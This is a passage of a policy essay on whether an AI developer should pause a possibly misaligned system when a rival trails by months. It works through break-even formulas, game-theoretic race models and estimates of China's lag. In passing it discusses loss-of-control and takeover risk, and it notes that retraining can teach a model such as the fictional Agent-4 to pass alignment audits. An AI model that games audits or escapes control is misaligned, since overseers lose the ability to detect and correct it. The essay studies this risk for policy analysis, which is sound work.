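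The warning sign can also change *Q*. If DeepCent used methods similar to OpenBrain's, evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned is also evidence that DeepCent's system is misaligned, as DeepCent itself concludes in the slowdown ending. If the fault came from something only OpenBrain did, *Q* does not change and OpenBrain is the more dangerous developer. In either case, an executive who learns of a fault in the company's own system has no obvious reason to assume that the rival's is worse.

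A high *Q* strengthens the case for a joint halt. When both sides stop under an agreement that holds, *r* is close to zero, and a pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk at all. The forum post *pausing ai is positive expected value* compares a 70% chance of a good outcome after pausing until 2100 with a 50% chance after rushing ahead in 2034. The comparison leaves out rivals, so the post's conclusion follows easily from those percentages but applies only to a pause that everyone joins.

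The formula also understates the value of a joint halt because it leaves out any damage the rival might do while the leader stays ahead. Suppose there is an even chance that the rival finishes its own system anyway. If each country's risk of losing control of a finished system is 0.20, the chance that at least one loses control is 0.28. If the rival is reckless and its risk is 0.50, that chance rises to 0.40. A joint halt that cut both countries' risks to 0.08 would lower the total to about 0.12 in either case, a reduction of 0.16 with the careful rival and 0.28 with the reckless one. Winning the race does not remove the danger from the rival's system unless the winner can also stop the rival, by agreement or by force.

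The same issue divides people who would all prefer a global pause. The writer Scott Alexander opposes a strategy he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, a reply to his essay, he thinks a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen. He therefore places much of his remaining hope in companies whose staff take alignment seriously, and thinks a campaign for those staff to stop or resign would reduce that hope. In the formula's terms, he expects *Q* to be higher than *R* once the careful developers have gone.

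The reply begins from the view that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. The break-even formula leaves this view out, because it gives a disaster caused by the leader the same weight as one caused by the rival. Someone who thinks causing a catastrophe is worse than failing to prevent one should give *R* extra weight, and would then stop in some cases where the formula favours continuing.

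A company that stops might also lower *Q*. The alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040* considers a leader that lets itself be overtaken, puts all its resources into safety research and gives the results to whoever is ahead. Lowering *Q* from 0.20 to 0.10 this way would raise the limit on *h* at *r* = 0.5 from 0.15 to 0.24. According to the summary in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, stopping would also show governments that the company is concerned enough to give up its lead. The new leader might not use the research properly, though the roadmap warns that this belief is conveniently self-serving for a company. The roadmap expects chief executives to reject the option in any case.

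### Inconclusive evidence

The estimate of a 20% risk already includes doubt about the evidence, so that doubt gives no extra reason to continue the race, though it does give a reason to investigate further if doing so doesn't take too much time or too many resources.

Suppose that shelving the system for good has an expected harm of 0.25 because it gives up the lead. After the first alarm alone, continuing has an expected harm of 0.20 and looks slightly better. The engineers could then run a second test, independent of the first and equally unreliable. Given a 40% chance that the system is misaligned, this test will raise an alarm half the time. An alarm would raise the risk of loss of control to 0.32, so the company would shelve the system and accept the expected harm of 0.25. A clean result would lower the risk to 0.08, and the company would continue.

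Even this mediocre test lowers expected harm from 0.20 to 0.165, so the company should wait for the result if the delay adds less than 0.035 to expected harm. A perfect test would lower expected harm by 0.10. If waiting would add more than that, continuing on weak evidence can be the right choice.

Information has no value if no result would change the decision. If executives would continue after a second and a third warning sign, inconclusive evidence is not their reason for continuing. Asking them beforehand which result would make them stop would show whether they are sincere when they give that reason.

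A post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes how a developer could use the time. When audits show signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the approximate cause, rewinds the last stages of training as far as necessary and tries again using what it has learned. If attempts keep failing in the same way, it changes its plans and tries to explain why alignment looks intractable. A developer who used the probe described above and restarted until a model passed would still accept a misaligned model about once in 15 times, assuming that each attempt is an independent draw. The rate would be higher if training taught the models to pass the audit, as OpenBrain's retraining does with Agent-4.

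If the leader learns nothing during a pause, *R′* equals *R* and the right side of the break-even condition is zero. The pause can then be worthwhile only if a rival in the lead would be less harmful than the leader's own system. Otherwise it risks the lead for no gain. Gan also finds that waiting without learning increases the total risk even if no rival exists, because a model already in use poses some danger every month.

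A pause can also help the leader learn what its rival intends. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. The US would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and it would then go as slowly as it could without losing. If the US can resume quickly, it risks only part of its lead to find out whether China would stop, though it may struggle to tell when talks have failed.

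Fist and Khan suggest that the US start building the ability to slow AI research now, before anyone has to choose whether to use it, through steps that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. A government that already knows how to verify a pause could end one sooner if the rival kept going, so preparation lowers *r* whatever the evidence later shows.

### How much safety a few months buy

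Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk of losing control, and estimates differ widely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 20% even if Anthropic leads by three months and uses the time to build more carefully. He thinks the risk would be much lower with a lead of two or three years, well used for safety, but he does not expect anyone to have such a lead. He doubts that current methods would work on systems far more capable than people, and he thinks automated research could produce such systems quickly. Developers would then have to use AI to improve their safety methods just as fast.

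An earlier framework, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), ties the time available for safety research to political will. Strong international cooperation could give researchers ten years, and the US government could secure one to three. A leading company relying on its own lead would have two to nine months. The *AI 2040* roadmap covers a similar case, a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months, and calls misaligned takeover "arguably the most likely outcome" of its own plan. It would still have the company proceed at substantial risk in some situations, on the view that the dangers from outside the company would be greater.

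Lifland says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that another year or two of research, even sped up by AI, would be enough to know with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's Plan A therefore delays superintelligence by a decade. Because the American lead is much shorter than that, Lifland concludes that very low risk probably requires an international agreement.

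Amodei is more optimistic about what developers can do. He writes that with the right choices "we can make [the risks] very small", and he rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Gan reports that Amodei thinks slower capability growth could give developers a year or two to work on alignment, study the inner workings of models and run tests. Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

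Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends, among other things, on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see inside it and whether they will hold it back "when something looks wrong". The rival-lag argument is a case for not holding it back. Amodei's optimism alone therefore cannot support continuing with a suspect system, because the low risk he describes depends partly on developers being willing to stop.

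Lifland and Amodei are both discussing how to reach a very small risk, but a pause can be worthwhile long before that. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, slowing development through outside risk assessments cuts the chance of takeover from 75% to about 40% while the US stays ahead of China. That risk is still appalling, but if China's own risk were also 75%, the slowdown would be worthwhile under the formula, even at *h* = 1, as long as the chance of losing the lead was below about 58%. A few months can therefore be very valuable even if real safety takes many years.

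Gan uses the same example to model how risk falls over time. In the model, each month of safety research reduces all later danger by a fixed proportion, chosen so that a year's pause with normal safety work produces the 40% outcome. If the developer also moves its capability researchers' computing power into safety research, learning is 2.16 times as fast, and a year's pause at the start cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. The same formula gives a risk of about 62% after a two-month pause, 55% after three months and 37% after six.

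On these figures, the first six months of safety research reduce the risk by 38 percentage points and the next six by 22. Using OpenBrain's two-month lead would reduce it by 13 points, which is useful but would still leave the risk high. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, a year of it would achieve about what six months does here. Gan presents the inputs as judgments rather than estimates, so the percentages show what the AI Futures Project's example implies.

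The model assumes that each month of research helps about as much as the one before, with no minimum amount of work needed before anything improves. This assumption matters as much as the model's numbers. Alignment might instead require solving every one of several problems. If there were three independent problems, each with a 60% chance of being solved, the chance of solving all three would be 22%. Raising each chance from 60% to 70% would add 13 percentage points to the total, while raising each from 80% to 90% would add 22. Early progress would then improve the chance of success less than later progress, and a short pause might end before the research had made much difference.

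A strict safety target makes short pauses look less useful even in Gan's model. In one test, each of three companies must keep its monthly chance of catastrophe to about 1.6%, close to a limit the AI Futures Project suggested. Getting the final system under that limit takes at least 17 months of safety research using all of a company's computing power. The schedule allows 30 months, with 18 months of normal development and a year's delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the model assumes, no plan can meet both the limit and the deadline.

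### Which months, and which activity

A pause can also gain much less time than it lasts. Lifland estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects that this is slightly too low. A rule that developers wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. Waiting periods of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These are median projections with wide uncertainty, but by these estimates a pause in one activity may have little effect on either a developer's lead or safety, so calling it reckless or responsible would be an exaggeration.

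The AI Futures Project would rather use the lead late in the process, when stronger AIs can help more with safety research and moving too fast is most dangerous. Under the roadmap, a company would likewise pause once its systems can automate both AI development and safety research, accepting some risk before then. The company would use most of its lead during the pause, but keep enough for the AIs to proceed carefully after they take over the work.

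In Gan's main scenario, the best time to pause is at the start, when AI first automates all coding, because findings from that pause protect every later model and the model in use during it is still fairly safe. Waiting becomes much better only if safety research grows more productive as models improve and earlier findings also lose much of their value. If research becomes three times as productive and earlier findings lose half their value, the best year-long pause starts about nine months in. That pause still leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing at once.

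Gan separates the danger of building a stronger model from the danger of using the existing one. Stopping development removes only the first. In the main scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months. After about month 16, pausing for another month with normal safety work does more harm than good, because the model in use is so dangerous that the exposure outweighs what researchers learn.

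If Agent-4 is the danger, pausing the training of its successor while Agent-4 still runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity would give up part of the lead and keep much of the risk. This objection doesn't apply to shelving Agent-4, as OpenBrain's safety team wanted.

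## What mathematical models of technology races predict

The break-even formula holds the rival's behaviour fixed. But in a race, the rival also chooses how much risk to take, based on what it expects the leader to do. Game theorists look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. If two developers each expect the other to cut corners on safety, both may do so and end up in more danger than either wanted, with no better chance of winning.

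### Racing to the Precipice

Many later models build on the one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
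- A team's score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*.

The number *e* is the *enmity* between teams and plays the same role as *h* in the break-even formula. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, which is decisive if capabilities differ by a fraction of a point but barely helps if they differ by ten.

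Take two teams that know each other's position. The leader has a capability of 1.5, the follower has 1.2, and enmity is 0.6. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, for a score of 1.0. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, and its AI would then work about 20% of the time, which is worth 0.2 to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works half the time, and the follower values that success at 0.4, which also comes to 0.2. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose any higher level of safety, the follower would gain by cutting corners and winning. So the leader can afford this much safety and no more:

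*s* = (leader's capability − follower's capability) / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

The chance of disaster in this example is 50%. It falls to zero if the gap doubles to 0.6, and rises to 83% if the gap shrinks to 0.1. With the original gap and an enmity of 1, it is 70%. The leader wins in every case, so the follower's closeness affects only how dangerous the winning system is.

This is roughly how OpenBrain's executives reason when they point to DeepCent, and the model supports the prediction that a leader with a close rival will take more risk. That doesn't make the risk a good idea, because both teams would do better if they could commit to complete safety. The leader would still win, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.5 to 1, while the follower's would rise from 0.2 to 0.4.

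### What happens when rivals know each other's position

Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases. Teams may know nobody's capability, including their own, or only their own, or everyone's. When nobody knows anything, every team chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), again up to a maximum of 1. When each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1). Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

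| Teams | *µ* | *e* | Nobody's known | Only own known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when capability counts for more. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, with *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because a weak team taking chances is less likely to win against more rivals.

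Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if the others are weak too. When every team's capability is public, even a very strong leader cuts safety if another strong team is just behind. But the last row of the table shows that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and cutting corners greatly improves a team's chance of winning.

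Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax the rule that the highest score always wins. In their two-state model, state *i* wins with probability

*e*^(*mk*ᵢ) / (*e*^(*mk*ᵢ) + *e*^(*mk*ⱼ))

where *k* is capability minus safety, the *e* here is the mathematical constant, and *m* is the race's *decisiveness*. At *m* = 0 the winner is a coin toss. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the Armstrong model returns.

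More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. Decisiveness, *m*, also determines whether knowing the rival's position increases the risk. In the main illustration, with *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. At that value, a state half a point ahead on score still wins 95% of the time, so a small amount of luck is enough to reverse the earlier result that public knowledge is riskier. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are level gain less by taking risks when luck may decide the race anyway.

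So the two papers conflict because they make different assumptions about luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, or when researchers expect quick progress and are certain about the key technical facts. Late-stage AI research might well fit this description. If it does, an accurate report that a rival is two months behind is dangerous information.

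In another version of the model, the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. Both sides are then less careful, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions while the other shares the benefit. This version probably describes AI better, since a trailing company's system could also escape.

### Leaders and frustrated laggards

In these models the teams choose once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that choose again in every period and can wait until they understand the technology better. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both can see, and a fixed chance of moving up a level each period. It can deploy the most advanced version its knowledge allows, which carries a disaster risk of *δ*₀, or a version one level below, which carries a smaller risk of *δ*₁. Deployment can also fail without causing a disaster,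 and then the race continues. At level 3 the technology is safe and certain to work. The payoff is 0 for winning, −*e* for losing and −1 for each state if there is a disaster, with *e* below 1.

Suppose both states are at level 2, and let *b* be the chance that deploying the basic version ends the race, in victory or disaster. If both wait, each has an even chance of losing, so each has an expected loss of *e*/2. A state that deploys the basic version now gains *be*/2 on average and adds a disaster risk of *δ*₁. Waiting is therefore stable as long as *be* is at most 2*δ*₁.

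A state stuck at level 1 is in a worse position. It is likely to lose if it waits, and the only version it can deploy is its most advanced one, at the higher risk. For a range of risks and learning speeds, three patterns follow:

- When *be* is low, nobody deploys early and there is no disaster.
- When it is moderate, the laggard waits until it catches up and then both sides deploy, so a tie is more dangerous than a gap.
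- When it is high, the laggard gambles at once, so a gap is more dangerous than a tie.

Stafford and colleagues describe the dangerous case as a frustrated but capable laggard. When a laggard is too far behind to win even by gambling, it gives up, and the risk is often at its lowest.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model a smaller gap between known positions always increases the danger. In the one-shot models, catching up mainly puts pressure on the leader. In this model, it also gives the laggard a better understanding of the technology, so the laggard can deploy the same capability at risk *δ*₁ instead of *δ*₀ and has a fair chance of winning if it waits. Whether a narrowing lag raises or lowers the danger therefore depends on whether the follower is learning to control its systems as it catches up. A follower that had copied the leader's capabilities but not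 its safety research would fit Armstrong and colleagues' model better.

When a disaster would hurt both sides, a leader may, in equilibrium, deploy early to end the race before a desperate laggard causes one. This is a formal version of the worry about a reckless rival. Stafford and colleagues note in an extension that the motive disappears if an accident harms only the state that caused it. *To regulate or not* (2019), which models how safe and unsafe behaviour spreads among competitors, leaves this motive out because it assumes that only the unsafe developer bears the risk. There is some experimental support for the idea that laggards take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who fell behind in a simple race game chose unsafe development more often.

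Another result is that extra safeguards can make a race more dangerous by making the technology just safe enough to use. In a numerical example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most advanced version if its disaster risk is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the laggard can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too. A partial fix that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make the whole race more dangerous. OpenBrain's light retraining of Agent-4 could have the same effect even if it made the model somewhat safer.

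In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. When the prize is large, the bargain holds only for some sizes of the gap between them. A lead can therefore help the leader reach an agreement as well as win.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who expect a race often describe it as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. A 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites, has the phrase in its title. In a *trust dilemma*, by contrast, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained and races only if it expects the other to race.

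In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They start from two beliefs that motivate the race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that anyone who holds these beliefs should expect three dangers.

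One risk of a race is war. If an American project threatened to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China would have reason to attack it before it was finished. The US could avoid this only if China didn't understand what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win. But if China didn't understand the stakes, the US would have no reason to race. Secrecy is implausible for projects that need enormous datacentres. And China would think it could win only if the race were so close that the US had no margin for safety.

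The next danger is losing control of the AI. An advantage over every other military and every other AI system probably requires a sudden jump in capability, which is when control methods are most likely to fail. If the US does keep control of the system, the few people who command it gain the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, which threatens the democracy the project was meant to protect.

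Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting game with the payoffs below, with the American payoff first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If *p* is the chance that China holds back, the US's expected payoff is 10*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so verification could be quite poor and still support an agreement. Roussel and colleagues also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

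The best reply is that racing is an equilibrium even in a trust dilemma. For someone who believes that China would not pause, *p* is close to zero, and racing is the right response in Katzke and Futerman's own table. They concede this in an example where the US is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the US holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds superintelligence, which the US considers as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. A state that cares about its own survival would build it. Their argument therefore shows that both countries should want an agreement, but not that either should stop alone.

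Someone making this reply can also question the payoff of 2 for racing alone. A state whose rival has really stopped can take its time, so it avoids much of the danger of haste. If racing alone were worth 9, the US would need to be at least 50% sure of Chinese restraint. If it were worth 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman can answer that a lone racer still risks being attacked and concentrates power, but they take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their assumptions alone can't determine the payoff.

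However, warning signs weaken the reply. In the example with 10% and 20%, evidence that raised the American risk to 25% would make stopping the better choice, even with no change in China and no agreement. Such evidence would be irrelevant only to someone nearly certain that China would build superintelligence and that this would be as bad as losing control.

Public statements don't show which game companies think they are playing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, report that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and replied, "I think so." Players in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a pause that bound everyone. To tell the games apart, one would need to know whether a company would secretly continue once it was sure the others had stopped.

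### Stopping in the middle of a race

Fudenberg and Koh's model is one of several recent ones that let developers stop partway. Two firms advance at the same speed, and each month of progress raises a firm's profits but adds a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that stops cannot restart. Suppose the risk is 5% a month. If another month of progress would raise a firm's profits by 8%, the firm continues even if its rival has stopped. If it would raise them by only 3%, the firm prefers to stop, provided its rival stops too.

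When each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past the point where risk overtakes profit growth. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then want to stop too. This result directly challenges the premise that the rival would not pause, but it depends on the rival seeing the same risk and caring about the same disaster.

The outcome also depends on detection and trust. Both firms may race until disaster strikes if news of a stop travels too slowly, or if each thinks the other is too likely to be a type that never stops. Faster detection can make matters worse for a while, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

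In that model, neither firm starts out behind, and they stay level until one of them stops. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a leader and a follower, and both can pause and resume. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms can race, and disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If racing raises both firms' profits by 4% a month, and keeping pace with safety knowledge raises them by 1%, two level firms are better off keeping pace once the risk from racing outweighs the extra 3% a month.

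At low risk, the firms race. At intermediate risk, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. At high risk, restraint is an equilibrium but racing by both is not. In the restrained equilibrium, the follower keeps racing while the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety or the follower catches up. The leader does this alone and out of self-interest. While it waits, it earns less as the follower closes the gap, but the danger falls. Once the two are level, they hold back together.

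In this equilibrium, however, evenly matched firms keep racing if they are already too far past the safety threshold, so a late warning may change nothing. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities for a time, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A lag measured by public releases gives the leader little protection against such hidden progress.

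*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives less reason to expect warnings to slow a race. It models a limited disaster that convinces everyone that a full one would be worse than they had thought. A full disaster would harm the leader and follower equally, so the harm cancels out when a player compares leading with following, and the pressure to deploy first remains. A player who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's even speeds up. By the same logic, a player who thought its own system was more dangerous should slow down. Agent-4's warning signs fit this last case because they concern a particular system, so the finding that the pressure remains doesn't apply to them.

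*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the pressure to race. In its model, three laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure taken from an example by the AI Futures Project. If all three were held to the same limit on the computing power they use for research, the transition would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%. Without that limit, raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25% would leave the risk at 54%.

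If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls by much less. This is a weaker version of the premise that rivals would not pause. But the model isn't evidence that laboratories will race, because Gan sets competition strong enough to make them race.

### What the models leave out

Each developer in these models has one set of aims and makes one decision, but OpenBrain's committee splits 6–4, and its safety team, executives and government members stand to lose different things. Disagreement within a rival matters too. If Washington thought a Chinese committee was about as likely to stop as to continue, *p* would be about one half, which is easily enough for restraint with Katzke and Futerman's payoffs. A model that treats China as a single determined racer excludes that possibility.

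Most of these models also leave out ambiguous evidence. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the firms know how risk rises with capability, and Stafford and colleagues' states know the odds of disaster for each version they might deploy. A real warning sign may be visible only to the developer that finds it. If OpenBrain stopped, DeepCent would have to guess whether its rival had found a serious fault, was bluffing, or was secretly continuing. The finding that a visible stop leads the rival to stop is much less secure when the rival can't see the reason for the first stop.

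The models also tend to let a follower advance independently of the leader. Stafford and colleagues give each state its own fixed chance of learning, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms can race at full speed whatever the other does. Because these models leave out how a follower benefits from the leader's work, they may overstate how much of its lead a leader would lose by pausing. Gan considers the opposite extreme, in which every laboratory publishes its findings immediately and all of them work from the same frontier. No laboratory can get ahead, and each one's research raises the danger for everyone, including itself, so they all slow to the pace that a common rule would set.

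## How far behind China is and what a pause would cost

Two premises of the rival-lag argument are that the rival is close behind and that a month's pause shortens the lead by a month. Both depend on how much Chinese developers gain from drafting, or following American ones.

### How to date a rival

scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two kinds of gap. A backward-looking gap is the time since the leader had what the follower has now. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach what the leader has now. The rival-lag argument depends on the forward-looking gap, because it is about when the rival could take over. But published figures usually look backward, since that requires only past test results. The two gaps are equal when both sides keep moving at the same steady speed.

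Epoch AI estimates how far China is behind by comparing when American and Chinese models reached the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI also tracks open-weight models, which anyone can download and which include many of the best Chinese models. Since January 2026, they have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 index points. Epoch AI's estimate in an earlier edition was three months and about 7 points.

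The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a gain of 8 points takes almost seven months rather than four. The two estimates may differ because models improve in jumps. Suppose an American company releases a model in January and another, 8 points better, in May. A Chinese model that matches the January model in May is four months behind by date, but at 14 points a year it needs about seven months to gain the remaining 8 points.

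Another method is to give both countries' models the same tasks, but the measured gap depends on whether the questions are public. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Chinese models were about four to six months behind American ones on public tests, and eight to ten months behind on private tests, whose questions stay secret. Tveit Ihle says Chinese laboratories appear, possibly unwittingly, to "teach to the test".

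*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) puts China's lag at around eight months, based on an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published in May 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months between leading Chinese open-weight models and the best closed ones, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports a joint American and British assessment that put Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities.

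| Who | When | What they compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 onwards | Chinese models on a capability index | 7 on average, range 4–14 |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Open-weight models on the same index | 4 on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of tests | About 8 |
| Tveit Ihle | By June 2026 | Chinese models on public tests | 4–6 |
| Tveit Ihle | By June 2026 | Chinese models on private tests | 8–10 |
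| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Chinese open-weight models against the best closed ones | 4–7 |
| US and UK governments | Mid-2026 | Kimi K3 on cyber tasks | About 6 |
| Amodei | September 2026 | His own judgment of the lead | Rarely more than 6–12 |

Most of these figures fall between four and ten months, and much of the spread comes from the choice of test. The private tests deserve more weight because the argument concerns a rival that could actually do what the leading system does. A single ranking also goes out of date quickly. According to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026), Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, after four American companies released new models.

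All the measurements use models that outsiders can test, so they miss unreleased ones. ChinaTalk cites evidence that Chinese laboratories tend to release their models quickly, which means the measurements miss more American capability than Chinese. Adding ChinaTalk's two-month adjustment for unreleased models to Epoch's average gives an internal lead of about nine months. Nobody outside the companies can check that adjustment, and its size changes whenever a company delays a release. If OpenAI held back a model because of a warning sign, China would appear to catch up even though OpenAI had lost no capability.

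### From sixteen times the chips to a seven-month lead

The remaining method estimates the lag from computing power. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that leading American laboratories have access to about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, including what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past, IFP expects that advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which leaves a lag of 6.5 months, close to what Epoch measures.

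Each equal step in capability takes a multiple of the previous computing power, so the lead grows with the number of doublings. Sixteen is four doublings, which makes each one worth 13/4 = 3.25 months:

lead from computing power = 3.25 × log₂(American computing power / Chinese computing power)

Recovering 6.5 months is then worth two doublings of computing power, which matches 80,000 Hours' comparison of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The formula simplifies IFP's estimate, but it helps show the possible effects of changing either country's computing power.

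Distillation saves so much computing power because a follower can train on another model's answers and skip much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem repeatedly and learns from what works. American companies now use more than half of their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

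IFP's estimate is uncertain at every step. There is little evidence about how much distillation helps, and some of it comes from experiments in which DeepSeek copied its own model, with full access to it. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues, also at IFP, had estimated that America had about ten times as much computing power as China, and had put the benefit of distillation at about seven months. The seven-month figure came from American industry, which wants protection from copying. Saif Khan told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation, but he co-wrote the August report, so his estimate is not independent support.

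The ratio of the two countries' total computing power may also be a poor measure of the gap between their best models. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* starts from a fivefold American advantage in computing power but predicts a lead of only three to six months, and notes that both countries divide their chips among many companies. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than any single training run. China could therefore concentrate its chips on one model and come closer to the leader than its total supply suggests.

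Some critics think distillation matters much less than IFP estimates. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) says that answers from frontier models give a training run a very useful start but are not the main driver of Chinese progress. Chinese labs have made their own advances, especially in efficiency. ChinaTalk replies that labs with more chips can run more experiments, and that Chinese discoveries also spread to American companies. So efficiency alone probably does not explain how China keeps up with so few chips.

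Ideas can spread even when no one copies a model's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several laboratories also followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own. Once one laboratory shows that something works, others know it is worth the effort. Because drafting includes such gains, ChinaTalk suspects it is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months. Blocking distillation would leave these gains in place, but a pause would reduce them because there would be fewer new results to follow.

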